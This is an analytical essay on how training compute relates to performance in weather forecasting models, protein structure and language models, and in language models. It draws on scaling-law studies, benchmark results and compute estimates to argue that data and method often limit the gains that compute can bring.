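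GraphCast takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours from now. It then uses its own prediction as input for the next step, and 40 steps make a ten-day forecast. Each state has 227 values at each of about a million points, which are 28 kilometres apart at the equator. During training, the team compared the predictions with ERA5 and adjusted the model's 36.7 million parameters to reduce the squared error. They began with one-step forecasts and worked up to 12 steps, or three days, so that the model learned to make predictions from input that contained its own errors.

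Training took about four weeks on 32 of Google's TPU v4 chips. Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues estimate in *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training* (2026) that it used about 10²¹ FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would do that much computation in about 25 seconds. The trained model produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip, while HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physical model, takes about an hour on a supercomputer.

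GraphCast had a lower error than HRES on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time (how far ahead the forecast is) when tested on weather from 2018, which was not in its training data. Most of the combinations where HRES did better were in the stratosphere. GraphCast also predicted the positions of tropical cyclones more accurately between 18 hours and 4.75 days ahead.

The comparison between GraphCast and HRES has some limits. The team scored GraphCast against ERA5 but HRES against ECMWF's operational starting states, because each model would otherwise begin with an error. They left out rainfall because ERA5's rainfall data are biased, and they compared cyclone tracks only for storms that both models detected.

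### Blurred forecasts

Measuring forecasts by squared error favors those that hedge. If a storm may pass north or south of a city, a forecast that spreads a weak storm over both areas will score better on average than one that shows a sharp storm in one place and is sometimes wrong. Training GraphCast over more steps lowered its error at long lead times but also smoothed its maps. To check whether smoothing explained GraphCast's advantage, Lam and colleagues applied the best possible smoothing to both models' forecasts. GraphCast still had lower error on 88% of the targets, so most of its advantage did not come from smoothing. Smoothing is still a problem for anyone who needs to know a storm's peak wind, because a smoothed forecast can put the storm in the right place but make it too weak.

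Subramanian and colleagues tested their models on Typhoon Hagibis, which hit Japan in October 2019, and more compute helped. In forecasts started three and five days before landfall, the larger models kept the storm's structure, while the smaller ones lost it and produced artificial patterns. This is only one storm, however, and at least two of the smaller models had trained too briefly. The team also restored fine detail with little extra compute by changing the training objective for the last 5% of training. This barely changed the average error, although some of the detail added five days ahead was noise.

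Another remedy is to produce many forecasts instead of one. GenCast, a later DeepMind model, generates an ensemble of forecasts. Each one can show a sharp storm, and the differences between them show the uncertainty.

### Learned models in daily use

ECMWF began running its own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), operationally on 25 February 2025. According to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), it outperforms the physical system on the vast majority of variables and lead times, and its forecasts are ready earlier. *Beyond Resolution* (2025), a review of weather data for Alpine energy, describes AIFS as about 1,000 times as energy-efficient as conventional systems. A 51-member ensemble version followed in July 2025.

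ECMWF has since extended the model to the ocean. In *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026), a version that includes ocean waves had wave-height errors about 10% smaller than those of ECMWF's physical wave model, measured against buoy and satellite data. This means it can forecast roughly a day further ahead with the same accuracy. In NOAA's temperature forecasts, a one-day gain has historically accompanied a more than tenfold increase in compute.

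Even so, the learned models may still depend on supercomputers. *AIFS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) explains that models of this kind train on ERA5 and start their real-time forecasts from conditions prepared by a physical forecasting system. *MAUSAM* (2025), an assessment of AI forecasts of the South Asian monsoon, adds that ECMWF fine-tuned AIFS on analyses from its operational physical system. Physical simulation therefore contributed to every training example and still contributes to each day's starting conditions. The thousandfold energy saving applies only to producing the forecast, and it would be much smaller if it included a share of the work behind the training data and starting conditions.

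The objection is strongest for the starting states, which someone has to compute several times a day for as long as the learned model is in use. It is weaker for the training data, because ECMWF had to produce ERA5 only once and many teams have used it since. ERA5 also combines simulation with observations, which repeatedly pull the simulation back towards the real weather. This helps explain how a learned model can beat the physical model behind its data. A model trained only on simulation would learn the simulator's errors as well.

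So most of the large-scale computation now happens at an earlier stage, much as a chess program can look up endgames that a large computer solved years ago. A university with a few dozen chips can now train a leading weather model, as long as ECMWF or a similar centre keeps supplying the data.

### How far the scaling goes

Learned models allow a cleaner test of compute than the historical record does. Subramanian and colleagues, most of them at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, ran one with a plain version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. For each of a series of compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁶ and 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, they trained models of many sizes and estimated the best size. The lowest loss, measured as the squared error of six-hour forecasts, followed a power law in training compute C:

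loss ∝ C^(−0.217)

Ten times the compute cut the loss by 39% and the typical error, which is the square root of the loss, by 22%. To get this result, a developer has to split the extra compute between making the model about 3.8 times as large and training it on about 2.7 times as many examples. The gain also depends on the variable, with squared error falling by about 60% for pressure but by little more than a third for moisture.

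The design of the network mattered as much as a large increase in compute. A model from this series matched GraphCast on most variables with less than a tenth of its training compute, although it was weaker on temperature near the ground. Its main training run took six hours on 32 Nvidia A100 chips. GraphCast's type of network spends much of its time moving data in and out of memory, leaving the processors idle. *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this type of network used about 1% of an H100's peak speed, compared with 37% for Aurora, a Microsoft model. The same cluster can therefore do 36 times as much useful arithmetic with Aurora's design as with GraphCast's.

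Yu and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, trained five models on the same ERA5 data. Training on ten times as many examples, counting repeats, lowered the loss by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2, depending on the model, and Aurora gained most. This also took about ten times the compute. In the Berkeley experiments, a tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by a factor of only 1.6, probably because the Zurich team stopped before their models had seen all the data once, when loss still falls quickly. The Zurich team also found that, as compute grows, more of it should go to longer training than to larger models.

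Both studies measured loss only six hours ahead, but most users care about the coming days. Kiefer, Balaprakash and Wang (2026), in *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data*, repeated the Berkeley analysis for forecasts of up to ten days. Extra compute gave smaller proportional gains at longer lead times. The average across all variables also hid large differences, and some variables, such as north–south wind near the surface after about a week, no longer followed a clear scaling law. Chaos is a likely reason, because small errors in the starting state grow until they dominate the forecast, and a bigger model can't remove them. Better observations may therefore improve a ten-day forecast more than a larger cluster would.

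Subramanian and colleagues then tested whether their law held beyond the range they had fitted it to. They trained two larger models, each about the size the law recommended for its budget.

| Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 37 million | about 10²¹ | Beat HRES on 90% of targets |
| Berkeley model within the fitted range | 204 million | 8 × 10¹⁹ with fine-tuning | Roughly matched GraphCast |
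| First extrapolation | 385 million | 3 × 10²⁰ | Missed its predicted loss |
| Second extrapolation | 1.24 billion | 2.25 × 10²¹ | Loss levelled off at about 0.005 |

A model trained with 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP reached a loss of 0.0068. Extending the slope from there gives a loss of about 0.0027 for the largest model, but its loss on new data levelled off at nearly twice that. Its loss on the training data kept falling almost to the predicted level, which suggests that the model was memorising ERA5. By the end of training, it had gone through the 38 years of data about 14 times. When the team retrained it with stronger safeguards against memorising, the gap between the two losses narrowed, but the loss on new data levelled off higher, at about 0.006.

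This is direct evidence against the strong claim, because compute and model size grew while the method and data stayed the same. Better tuning might have recovered part of the predicted gain, but tuning at this size would have taken too much compute. The plateau also came early, as the largest run used less than a hundred-thousandth of the 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP that a 100,000-chip cluster can deliver in 90 days. A company that applied such a cluster to this model and dataset would waste almost all of that compute.

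More varied data might raise this limit, and Subramanian and colleagues suggest adding records from other earth sciences. New weather observations accumulate only in real time. A supercomputer could simulate thousands of years of weather, much as AlphaZero generated its own games, but the simulated data would contain the simulator's errors, with no observations to correct them.

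## Protein structure prediction

A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually drawn from 20 kinds, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does, so biologists need it to understand many diseases and to design drugs. Measuring one shape in the laboratory can take months or years. Reading the sequence, the order of the amino acids, is far easier because DNA encodes it. Structure prediction uses a computer to work out the shape from the sequence.

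A protein has too many possible shapes to try them all. In 1969 the biologist Cyrus Levinthal estimated that a typical protein could take about 10³⁰⁰ shapes. Simulating the physics, as weather services do with the atmosphere, has also worked poorly. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, explain that such simulations need too much computation even for proteins of moderate size, and that it is hard to model protein physics accurately.

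### The CASP contests

Since 1994, researchers have tested their methods every two years in a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Protein Structure Prediction). The organisers hand out the sequences of proteins whose unpublished shapes laboratories have just measured or are still measuring. Teams submit predictions, and assessors compare them with the measured shapes. Nobody can train on the answers, which makes CASP more trustworthy than most benchmarks.

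The main score, GDT-TS, runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the predicted shape over the measured one and count the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their correct positions. (A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.) The score is the average of the four percentages:

GDT-TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

According to DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020), CASP's co-founder John Moult informally considers a score of about 90 competitive with laboratory results. The hardest category is free modelling, in which no protein with a similar known structure can serve as a template.

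*AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* reports that scores improved slowly from the mid-1990s until 2016, and that methods still could not predict difficult proteins accurately. DeepMind's first AlphaFold won in 2018 with scores of up to about 60 on the hardest targets. In 2020, the redesigned AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 across all targets and 87.0 in free modelling. Its median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best team.

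### AlphaFold 2 and the historical slope

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* compared performance with compute in five fields, including chess, weather forecasting and protein structure prediction. For proteins, each tenfold increase in compute went with a gain of 6.7 points in GDT-TS, a measure of prediction accuracy. The evidence is thin because the team searched about 200 CASP papers and found usable compute figures for only five systems. They guessed that AlphaFold 1 used four times the compute of a similar program.

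At 6.7 points per tenfold increase in compute, the 27-point rise from 60 to 87 would require about 11,000 times as much (10^(27/6.69)). The slope's standard error is 1.47, which with five data points gives a 95% range of roughly 2 to 11 points. At the steepest slope in that range, the rise would still require about 240 times as much compute, and at the shallowest, more than 10¹³ times.

AlphaFold 2 appears to follow the trend, but it is one of the five systems used to fit the line, and with so few points, a system at the far end pulls the line towards itself. The largest compute figure in the study is 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, which matches 16 of Google's TPU v3 boards running at peak speed for three weeks, roughly as DeepMind first described the training. At that level of compute, the fitted line gives a score of about 89.

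Jumper and colleagues later specified that they used 128 TPU v3 cores (the same 16 boards) for about a week of initial training and four days of fine-tuning. At 40% utilisation, that comes to about 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. A second estimate starts from the number of operations in one pass through the network, which *SimpleFold* (2025) puts at about 30 trillion. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* recommends multiplying that number by three, to include adjusting the parameters, and then by the number of training examples. For the 10 million examples of the initial stage, this gives 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, excluding fine-tuning and the repeated passes AlphaFold 2 makes over each protein.

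Training a single AlphaFold 2 model therefore took roughly 1 to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, about as much as training GraphCast. DeepMind trained five final models and an earlier one to help generate data, so the full set may have taken up to 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, and failed experiments would add more. DeepMind called the amount "relatively modest" by the standards of 2020.

An appendix to Thompson and colleagues' study contains a test that better isolates the effect of compute. Rosetta@home, a project that runs on volunteers' computers, kept its method fixed and calculated more candidate shapes for each protein. The results table shows gains of only 0.3 to 0.8 GDT-TS points per tenfold increase in compute, with the smallest gain on the hardest proteins. The accompanying text gives 3% to 8%, ten times as much, but the baseline scores in the table (0.32 to 0.77 on a scale of 0 to 1) support the lower figures.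 A gain of 27 points would take 10⁹⁰ times the compute at 0.3 points per tenfold increase, and still a billion times the compute at 3 points.

Compute explained 77% to 97% of the variation in these tests because nothing else changed, so the percentage can be high even if the effect is tiny. The experiment shows that more hardware could not have made Rosetta's method as accurate as AlphaFold 2. It covers only inference compute for one older method, so it does not show how training compute would have affected a neural network.

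### Where the gain came from

AlphaFold 2 gets much of its information from evolution. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only when the other changes too. The two positions then tend to change together across many species, even if they are far apart in the chain. Before predicting a shape, AlphaFold 2 searches databases for related proteins and lines up their sequences in a table called a multiple sequence alignment. The largest of these databases contains 2.2 billion sequences.

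Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy falls substantially when an alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, while going beyond 100 adds little. Removing two databases rich in sequences from soil, seawater and other environments lowered the average CASP14 score by 6.1 points. At the historical slope, an eightfold cut in compute would lower the score by the same amount. Removing only one of the two databases lowered the average score by less than a point, because their contents overlap.

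DeepMind also designed the network around the geometry of proteins. The network keeps one table for the aligned sequences and another for every pair of amino acids, and repeatedly uses each table to update the other. The updates to the pair table work on triangles of amino acids A, B and C, because the distances from A to B and from B to C limit how far apart A and C can be. A final module places the amino acids in space, and the network then takes its own prediction as input and refines it. DeepMind tested versions of the network with individual components removed and found that many of the components contributed to its accuracy.

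Academic researchers soon built a network on related ideas. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* reports accuracy approaching DeepMind's at CASP14. This result from a team outside DeepMind is good evidence that the ideas accounted for much of the accuracy.

The third ingredient was the Protein Data Bank, a public archive to which laboratories have contributed measured structures for decades, largely with public money. It held about 170,000 structures when DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2. Even at one month of work per structure, measuring them would have taken more than 14,000 years of laboratory time. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* reports that the archive grew by only 6.5% between 2022 and 2023. A company that buys a larger cluster therefore can't expect the supply of new structures to grow at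 the same rate as its computing power.

DeepMind used compute to expand its training data. An early version of the model predicted structures for about 356,000 sequences, and the team trained the final model on a mixture of three quarters confident predictions and one quarter measured structures. This improved accuracy considerably, but there is no exact rule for checking a predicted structure, as there is for scoring a game of Go, so DeepMind needed measured structures first.

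### Training on sequences alone

Protein language models avoid the shortage of known structures by learning from sequences, and public databases hold roughly 7 billion of these. As with a text model, the developer hides some amino acids in a sequence and trains the model to predict them from the rest. To predict them well, the model has to learn something about which amino acids occur together, and therefore, indirectly, something about structure.

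The best-known family is Meta's ESM-2, with versions from 8 million to 15 billion parameters. Meta measured their performance in perplexity, a form of loss that can be read as the number of equally likely amino acids left to choose from. Perplexity fell from about 10.5 for the smallest version to 6.4 for the largest. On ubiquitin, a small, well-studied protein, 74% of the amino acid contacts predicted by the 650-million-parameter version were correct, compared with 32% for an older statistical method, according to *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling* (2026).

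Meta then built a structure predictor, ESMFold, on top of ESM-2. It needs only the protein's own sequence and skips the slow database search. *Synthesizing Proteins on the Graphics Card* (2024) still judged alignment-based methods to be ahead. In 2024, EvolutionaryScale, a company founded by former Meta researchers, released ESM3, whose largest version has 98 billion parameters. ESM3 also trains on structures and descriptions of function, so comparing it with ESM-2 does not isolate the effect of size.

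| Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, one model | 95 million | about 1–3 × 10²¹ |
| ESM-2, medium version | 150 million | about 10²¹ |
| ESM-2, largest version | 15 billion | 10²² or more |
| xTrimoPGLM | 100 billion | about 6 × 10²³ |
| ESM3, largest version | 98 billion | about 10²⁴ |

*ProtModernBERT* (2026) gives the estimate for the medium ESM-2, and Epoch AI gives those for the largest ESM-2 and xTrimoPGLM. xTrimoPGLM is a Chinese model trained on 768 Nvidia A100 chips for more than five months. It beat the largest ESM-2 on most benchmark tasks, which supports the weak claim. But it used at least 200 times the compute of AlphaFold 2, and neither it nor ESM-2 improved structure prediction as much as AlphaFold 2 did at CASP14.

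### Larger models and the effects of mutations

Someone designing an enzyme or an antibody needs to know how a change to its sequence will affect the protein's function. A protein language model can estimate this without further training. The user compares the probabilities the model assigns to the original and mutated sequences, on the theory that harmful changes are rare in sequence databases because evolution has mostly removed them.

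*ProteinGym*, by Notin, Kollasch and colleagues, is the standard benchmark for this task. According to *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026), it draws on 217 laboratory experiments covering millions of mutated sequences. Each experiment measured the effects of many mutations in the same protein. Models are scored by rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the mutations in the correct order and 0 if its order is no better than chance.

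Notin later found that in several families of models, scores level off at around 1 billion parameters and decline beyond about 5 billion. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* that performance on fitness prediction declines beyond a certain model size. The leading methods combine alignments with three-dimensional structures, and even simple versions of this combination beat language models with billions of parameters.

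Hou and colleagues trace the problem to the probabilities the models assign. Model size, training data and chance events in training can all make a sequence's probability a less accurate measure of how well the protein works. For instance, a model that assigns a very high probability to the natural sequence may give nearly every mutation a very low one, so its scores barely distinguish harmful mutations from harmless ones.

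The databases are also a biased sample of life, because biologists have sequenced common laboratory organisms far more often than microbes from hot springs. Valence Labs' *Protein language models are biased by unequal sequence sampling* summarises a study which found that the species a protein comes from explains between 26% and 69% of the variation in the probability a model assigns to it, after controlling for the type of protein. A larger model can fit the imbalance in the data more closely, which lowers its loss without making it better at predicting which proteins work.

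In protein structure prediction, loss keeps improving but the practical score doesn't, so the argument for bigger machines fails at a later step than it did for the weather models.

Small models also do surprisingly well. Valence Labs' *Tackling protein language model training* reports that researchers at Genentech trained one in 24 GPU-hours that predicted mutation effects about as well as the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2, which had used more than 15,000 times as many GPU-hours. *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?* (Serrano, Ciudad and Molina, 2024) reports that a model with only 35 million parameters reached a perplexity comparable to that of the largest ESM-2. The Genentech result is more persuasive because perplexities from different test sets are hard to compare.

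However, smaller models don't always take less compute to train. *Structure-Aligned Protein Language Model* (2025) found that AMPLIFY, a family of models trained on more carefully chosen data, matched ESM-2 at almost half the size. But *ProtModernBERT* estimates that the 120-million-parameter AMPLIFY took 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, about 60% more than the 150-million-parameter ESM-2.

### The case for continuing to scale

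Supporters of scaling cite the loss of protein language models. *A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* (2025) notes that the loss closely follows a power law and that even models trained for a very long time still look undertrained, and concludes that larger models should bring substantial gains. That is a reasonable reading of the loss curves, but it does not account for the ProteinGym results, where a lower loss did not help.

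Training protein language models on more data may help more than adding parameters. *Scaling and Saturation Protein Language Models with Biological Data* describes models trained on yearly snapshots of a large sequence database from 2011 to 2024. Predictions of protein function improved as the database grew, although not every year, and showed no sign of levelling off. The biotechnology company Profluent trained its ProGen3 models on more than 3.4 billion sequences. Air Street Press' *Biology has scaling laws too* presents these models as evidence that scaling works in biology, but its author is an investor who describes himself as "long AI for science", so independent tests deserve more weight.

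In one such test, *From Words to Amino Acids* scored the predictions of each successive layer of the models on ProteinGym. The final layers of the largest ESM-2 models added little, while ProGen3 improved more steadily from layer to layer. This suggests that some of the plateau comes from how developers build and train these models, and that better design and training could make more use of the same compute.

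ProteinGym may also understate progress. Carlin objects that researchers report one average over very different experiments, including some in which engineers adapted a protein to bind a new molecule. The model has no information about that molecule, and training on more natural sequences would not supply it. This could explain why scores have a low ceiling, but it doesn't explain as easily why the largest models do worse than medium-sized ones.

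The 2026 study of ubiquitin also found a weakness that larger models did not fix. The study consistently swapped the letters that stand for amino acids, which preserves the pattern the older statistical method relies on, namely which positions change together. Arbitrary swaps mostly destroyed ESM-2's predictions, and the overlap with its original predictions stayed near zero from 8 million parameters (0.042) to 3 billion (0.035). Larger models did better only when the swaps stayed within groups of chemically similar amino acids. Nobody needs to relabel amino acids in practice, but the result suggests that larger models learned more about familiar chemistry without learning the general rule.

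Villalobos and Atanasov, who maintain a database of biology models at Epoch AI, found that training compute grew rapidly from 2017 to 2021 and has grown more slowly since. For the largest protein language models, Epoch AI estimates that training compute has recently grown 3.7-fold a year, with a wide margin of error. That is still fast, and either tight budgets or disappointing returns could explain the slowdown.

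### From a structure to a drug

Most conventional drugs are small molecules that attach to a protein and change what it does. A chemist can use a predicted structure to see where a molecule might fit, but still has to find one that binds tightly, leaves other proteins alone, reaches the right tissue and is safe and effective in patients. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind released in 2024, also predicts how proteins and small molecules fit together, but that covers only the early part of this work.

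Other drugs, such as antibodies, are proteins, and developers improve them by changing their sequences. *VenusMutHub* (2025) tested 23 models on 905 small sets of laboratory measurements. These sets are closer in size to what a typical project produces than the huge experiments in ProteinGym are. Models that used structure or evolutionary information were the most reliable, but on the sets with more than 28 mutations, the best rank correlation was only about 0.36. If the measurements roughly follow a bell curve, a model with that score picks the better of two mutants about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A laboratory still has to make and test the candidates.

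## Language models: from training compute to test scores

Most of the largest AI clusters exist to train and run language models. A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Its loss on each prediction is −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 10% gives 2.3. Researchers average the loss over text that was not in the training data. As with protein models, they often convert the average loss to perplexity, which is e raised to that average.

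### How loss falls with compute

Much of the confidence in scaling goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which found that loss fell as a power law in model size, the amount of text and training compute. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. For a given model size, the network's width and depth hardly mattered. When text was plentiful, loss was proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters, so a model ten times as large had a 16% lower loss.

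Kaplan and his co-authors also found that larger models learn more from each token. They concluded that a developer with more compute should use most of it to make the model larger. The 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* gives their exponents for compute as 0.73 for model size and 0.27 for text. With ten times the compute, a developer following this advice would train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, date from this period.

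*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) showed that this advice was wrong. DeepMind trained more than 400 models and found that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate, about 3.2-fold each for a tenfold increase in compute. To test this, it trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and about four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher and a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia on a wide range of tasks. Without any additional hardware, it scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, which was more than 7 points above Gopher.

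Part of the error arose because Kaplan's team left the embedding table out of its parameter counts. This table stores a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary and makes up a much larger share of a small model than of a big one. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) reports that embeddings account for 53% of its 23-million-parameter model and 15% of its 361-million-parameter one. A trend fitted to small models without the table therefore misjudges how fast model size should grow with compute. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) rechecked the newer advice and found it held up.

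Hoffmann's team summarised their results in a formula now known as the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The second term is the loss added by having too small a model, and the third is the loss added by having too little training text. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes because language is partly unpredictable. Many words could follow "she opened the", and even a perfect model could only give each its correct probability.

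Epoch AI's replication, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), reconstructed part of the data behind the formula and found that the published constants fitted it badly.

| Source of the constants | E | A | B | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406 | 411 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Epoch AI's refit | 1.82 | 482 | 2,085 | 0.348 | 0.366 |

The published and refitted constants imply different ways to divide training compute between model size and text. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total compute is C ≈ 6ND. For a fixed C, the loss is lowest where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, which makes the best model size proportional to C^(β/(α+β)). The paper recommends increasing size and text in equal proportion, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.5. The refitted constants give 0.51, which agrees with that advice, but the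 published ones give 0.45, which contradicts it.

Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens correspond to about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. On the refitted constants, a tenfold increase in compute, split evenly between size and text, works out as follows:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 = 1.974 | 7.2 |
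| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.817 + 0.055 + 0.049 = 1.921 | 6.8 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.817 + 0.037 + 0.032 = 1.886 | 6.6 |

The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by only 2.7%, although it removes a third of the reducible part. The next lowers it by 1.8%. Gopher was poorly balanced, and by the same formula a balanced model would have reached its loss with about half the compute.

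*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an account of deep learning theory, treats such scaling laws as local empirical models. The floor of 1.82 is an extrapolation, and no model has come close enough to test it.

### When fresh text runs out

The Chinchilla law assumes that the model trains on each token only once. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP (100,000 H100 chips for 90 days) needs about 32 trillion tokens, and a 90-day run on all of Colossus 2 would need more than 120 trillion. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues forecast that training sets would match the whole stock of public human-written text as early as 2026 (cited in Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*).

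Developers can go through the same text more than once. Chai and Xiong measured what this is worth by comparing models that repeated their text with models of the same size that saw every token once. If a model with U unique tokens and D tokens in total, counting repeats, reaches the loss that a single pass over U′ fresh tokens would give, then the average value of a repeated token is:

value = (U′ − U) / (D − U)

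A value of 1 means that repeated text is as good as new text. Repeats were nearly as good in the second pass, with values of 0.87 to 1.02. The average value fell to 0.5 after four or five passes for models with up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes for models with 300.

When the amount of unique text is fixed, adding compute eventually raises the loss. With 500 million unique tokens, Chai and Xiong's fitted curves reach their lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes, or about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Beyond that point, enlarging the model or adding passes makes the loss worse, because the model increasingly memorises its training text. Repeating one block of text several times in a row before moving on to the next also raised the loss substantially compared with spreading the repeats out.

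Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found the same reversal in hundreds of small models at Cornell. An earlier law for repeated text allowed for diminishing returns but could never predict harm. They added a penalty for memorising to the Chinchilla law, which in its simplest form is:

penalty = P · R · N/U

Here R is the number of extra passes and P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with the size of the model and shrinks with the amount of unique text. The team then trained the models that each law recommended for the same 500 million tokens:

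| Law followed | Perplexity at 10¹⁹ FLOP | Perplexity at 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, treating repeats as new text | 18.95 | 20.44 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 18.48 | 17.73 |

Doubling the compute under the Chinchilla law produced a worse model. Under the new law, the extra compute went into a 2.2-billion-parameter model trained on only three passes through the text, and perplexity fell.

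Changing the training method pushes the limit back further. Weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training, discourages memorising. Kim, Kotha and colleagues found in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that with scarce text the best weight decay is 30 times the usual setting. Baron and his co-authors worked out how to raise it with model size and number of passes. They also trained several models on the same text from different random starting points and averaged their predictions (ensembling). On 100 million tokens, an older recipe reached its best loss of 3.35 at 10¹⁹ FLOP, and its loss rose with more compute. With both changes, the loss was 3.27 at the same compute and below 3.20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. Adjusting the settings without ensembling only delayed the rise in loss.

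These results count against the strong claim taken literally, since more compute made the models worse when the text and methods stayed the same. They are much better for companies that can change their methods, although anyone who uses an ensemble has to run all its members, which multiplies the compute needed for each answer. It is also unclear how well the findings hold at larger scales. Baron's largest run used about a three-millionth of the compute that a 100,000-chip cluster can deliver in 90 days. Q Labs, the company behind that work, has nevertheless extrapolated its law over nine orders of magnitude in compute, to 5 trillion tokens and 10²⁹ FLOP. *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best ensemble at that scale would have about 7,000 times as many parameters as the Chinchilla law prescribes.

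### From loss to tasks

Users want correct answers from a language model rather than a low loss, and loss is less closely related to accuracy than to training compute.

On some tasks, models stay near chance over a wide range of sizes and then improve abruptly. Researchers call this emergence. If it is common, a developer can't tell from small models whether a larger one will solve a given problem. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, the scorer accepts it only if every token is right, and the model gets each token right with the same independent probability. The share of correct answers is then that probability to the tenth power:

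| Accuracy per token | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

The left-hand column shows accuracy per token rising steadily, while the score in the right-hand column stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. Measuring accuracy per token would have made that sharp rise predictable.

This is a good argument about forecasting, but it is less conclusive than it seems. A program with one wrong token may not run, so for many users the all-or-nothing score is the right one and the jump is real. Better metrics also don't remove all the irregularity, according to the evidence reviewed in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026). *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) discusses earlier work in which accuracy stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level, then improved.

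In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often task performance can be predicted from scale. They found a smooth relationship between loss and score in 18 of the tasks, or 39%. In the rest, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, showed no trend or were too noisy to read. The result could also depend on the details of the test. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, followed a clean curve in one group's experiments and an up-and-down curve in another's.

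The 39% figure is easy to misuse because it counts only tasks whose scores fit a simple curve. A task on which larger models suddenly do much better counts as a failure. Lourie's team also relied on existing models, some of which covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal a real trend.

At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, got much better predictions by leaving loss out altogether. They ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and fitted this curve to each of 12 benchmarks:

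−ln(Q) = A / C^α

Q is the accuracy, corrected for guessing on multiple-choice tests, and A and α differ between benchmarks. Fits to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute, with an average error of 2 percentage points. The largest error, 5.6 points, was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

That impressive result shows that task scores are often more orderly than Lourie's count suggests. But Krajewski's team fitted the curve only to models that already scored at least 5 points above chance. The curve can therefore predict how fast a skill will grow after it has appeared, but it is little help in predicting when a model will first acquire one. The prediction also covered less than a tenfold increase in compute, and every model in the comparison came from the same team.

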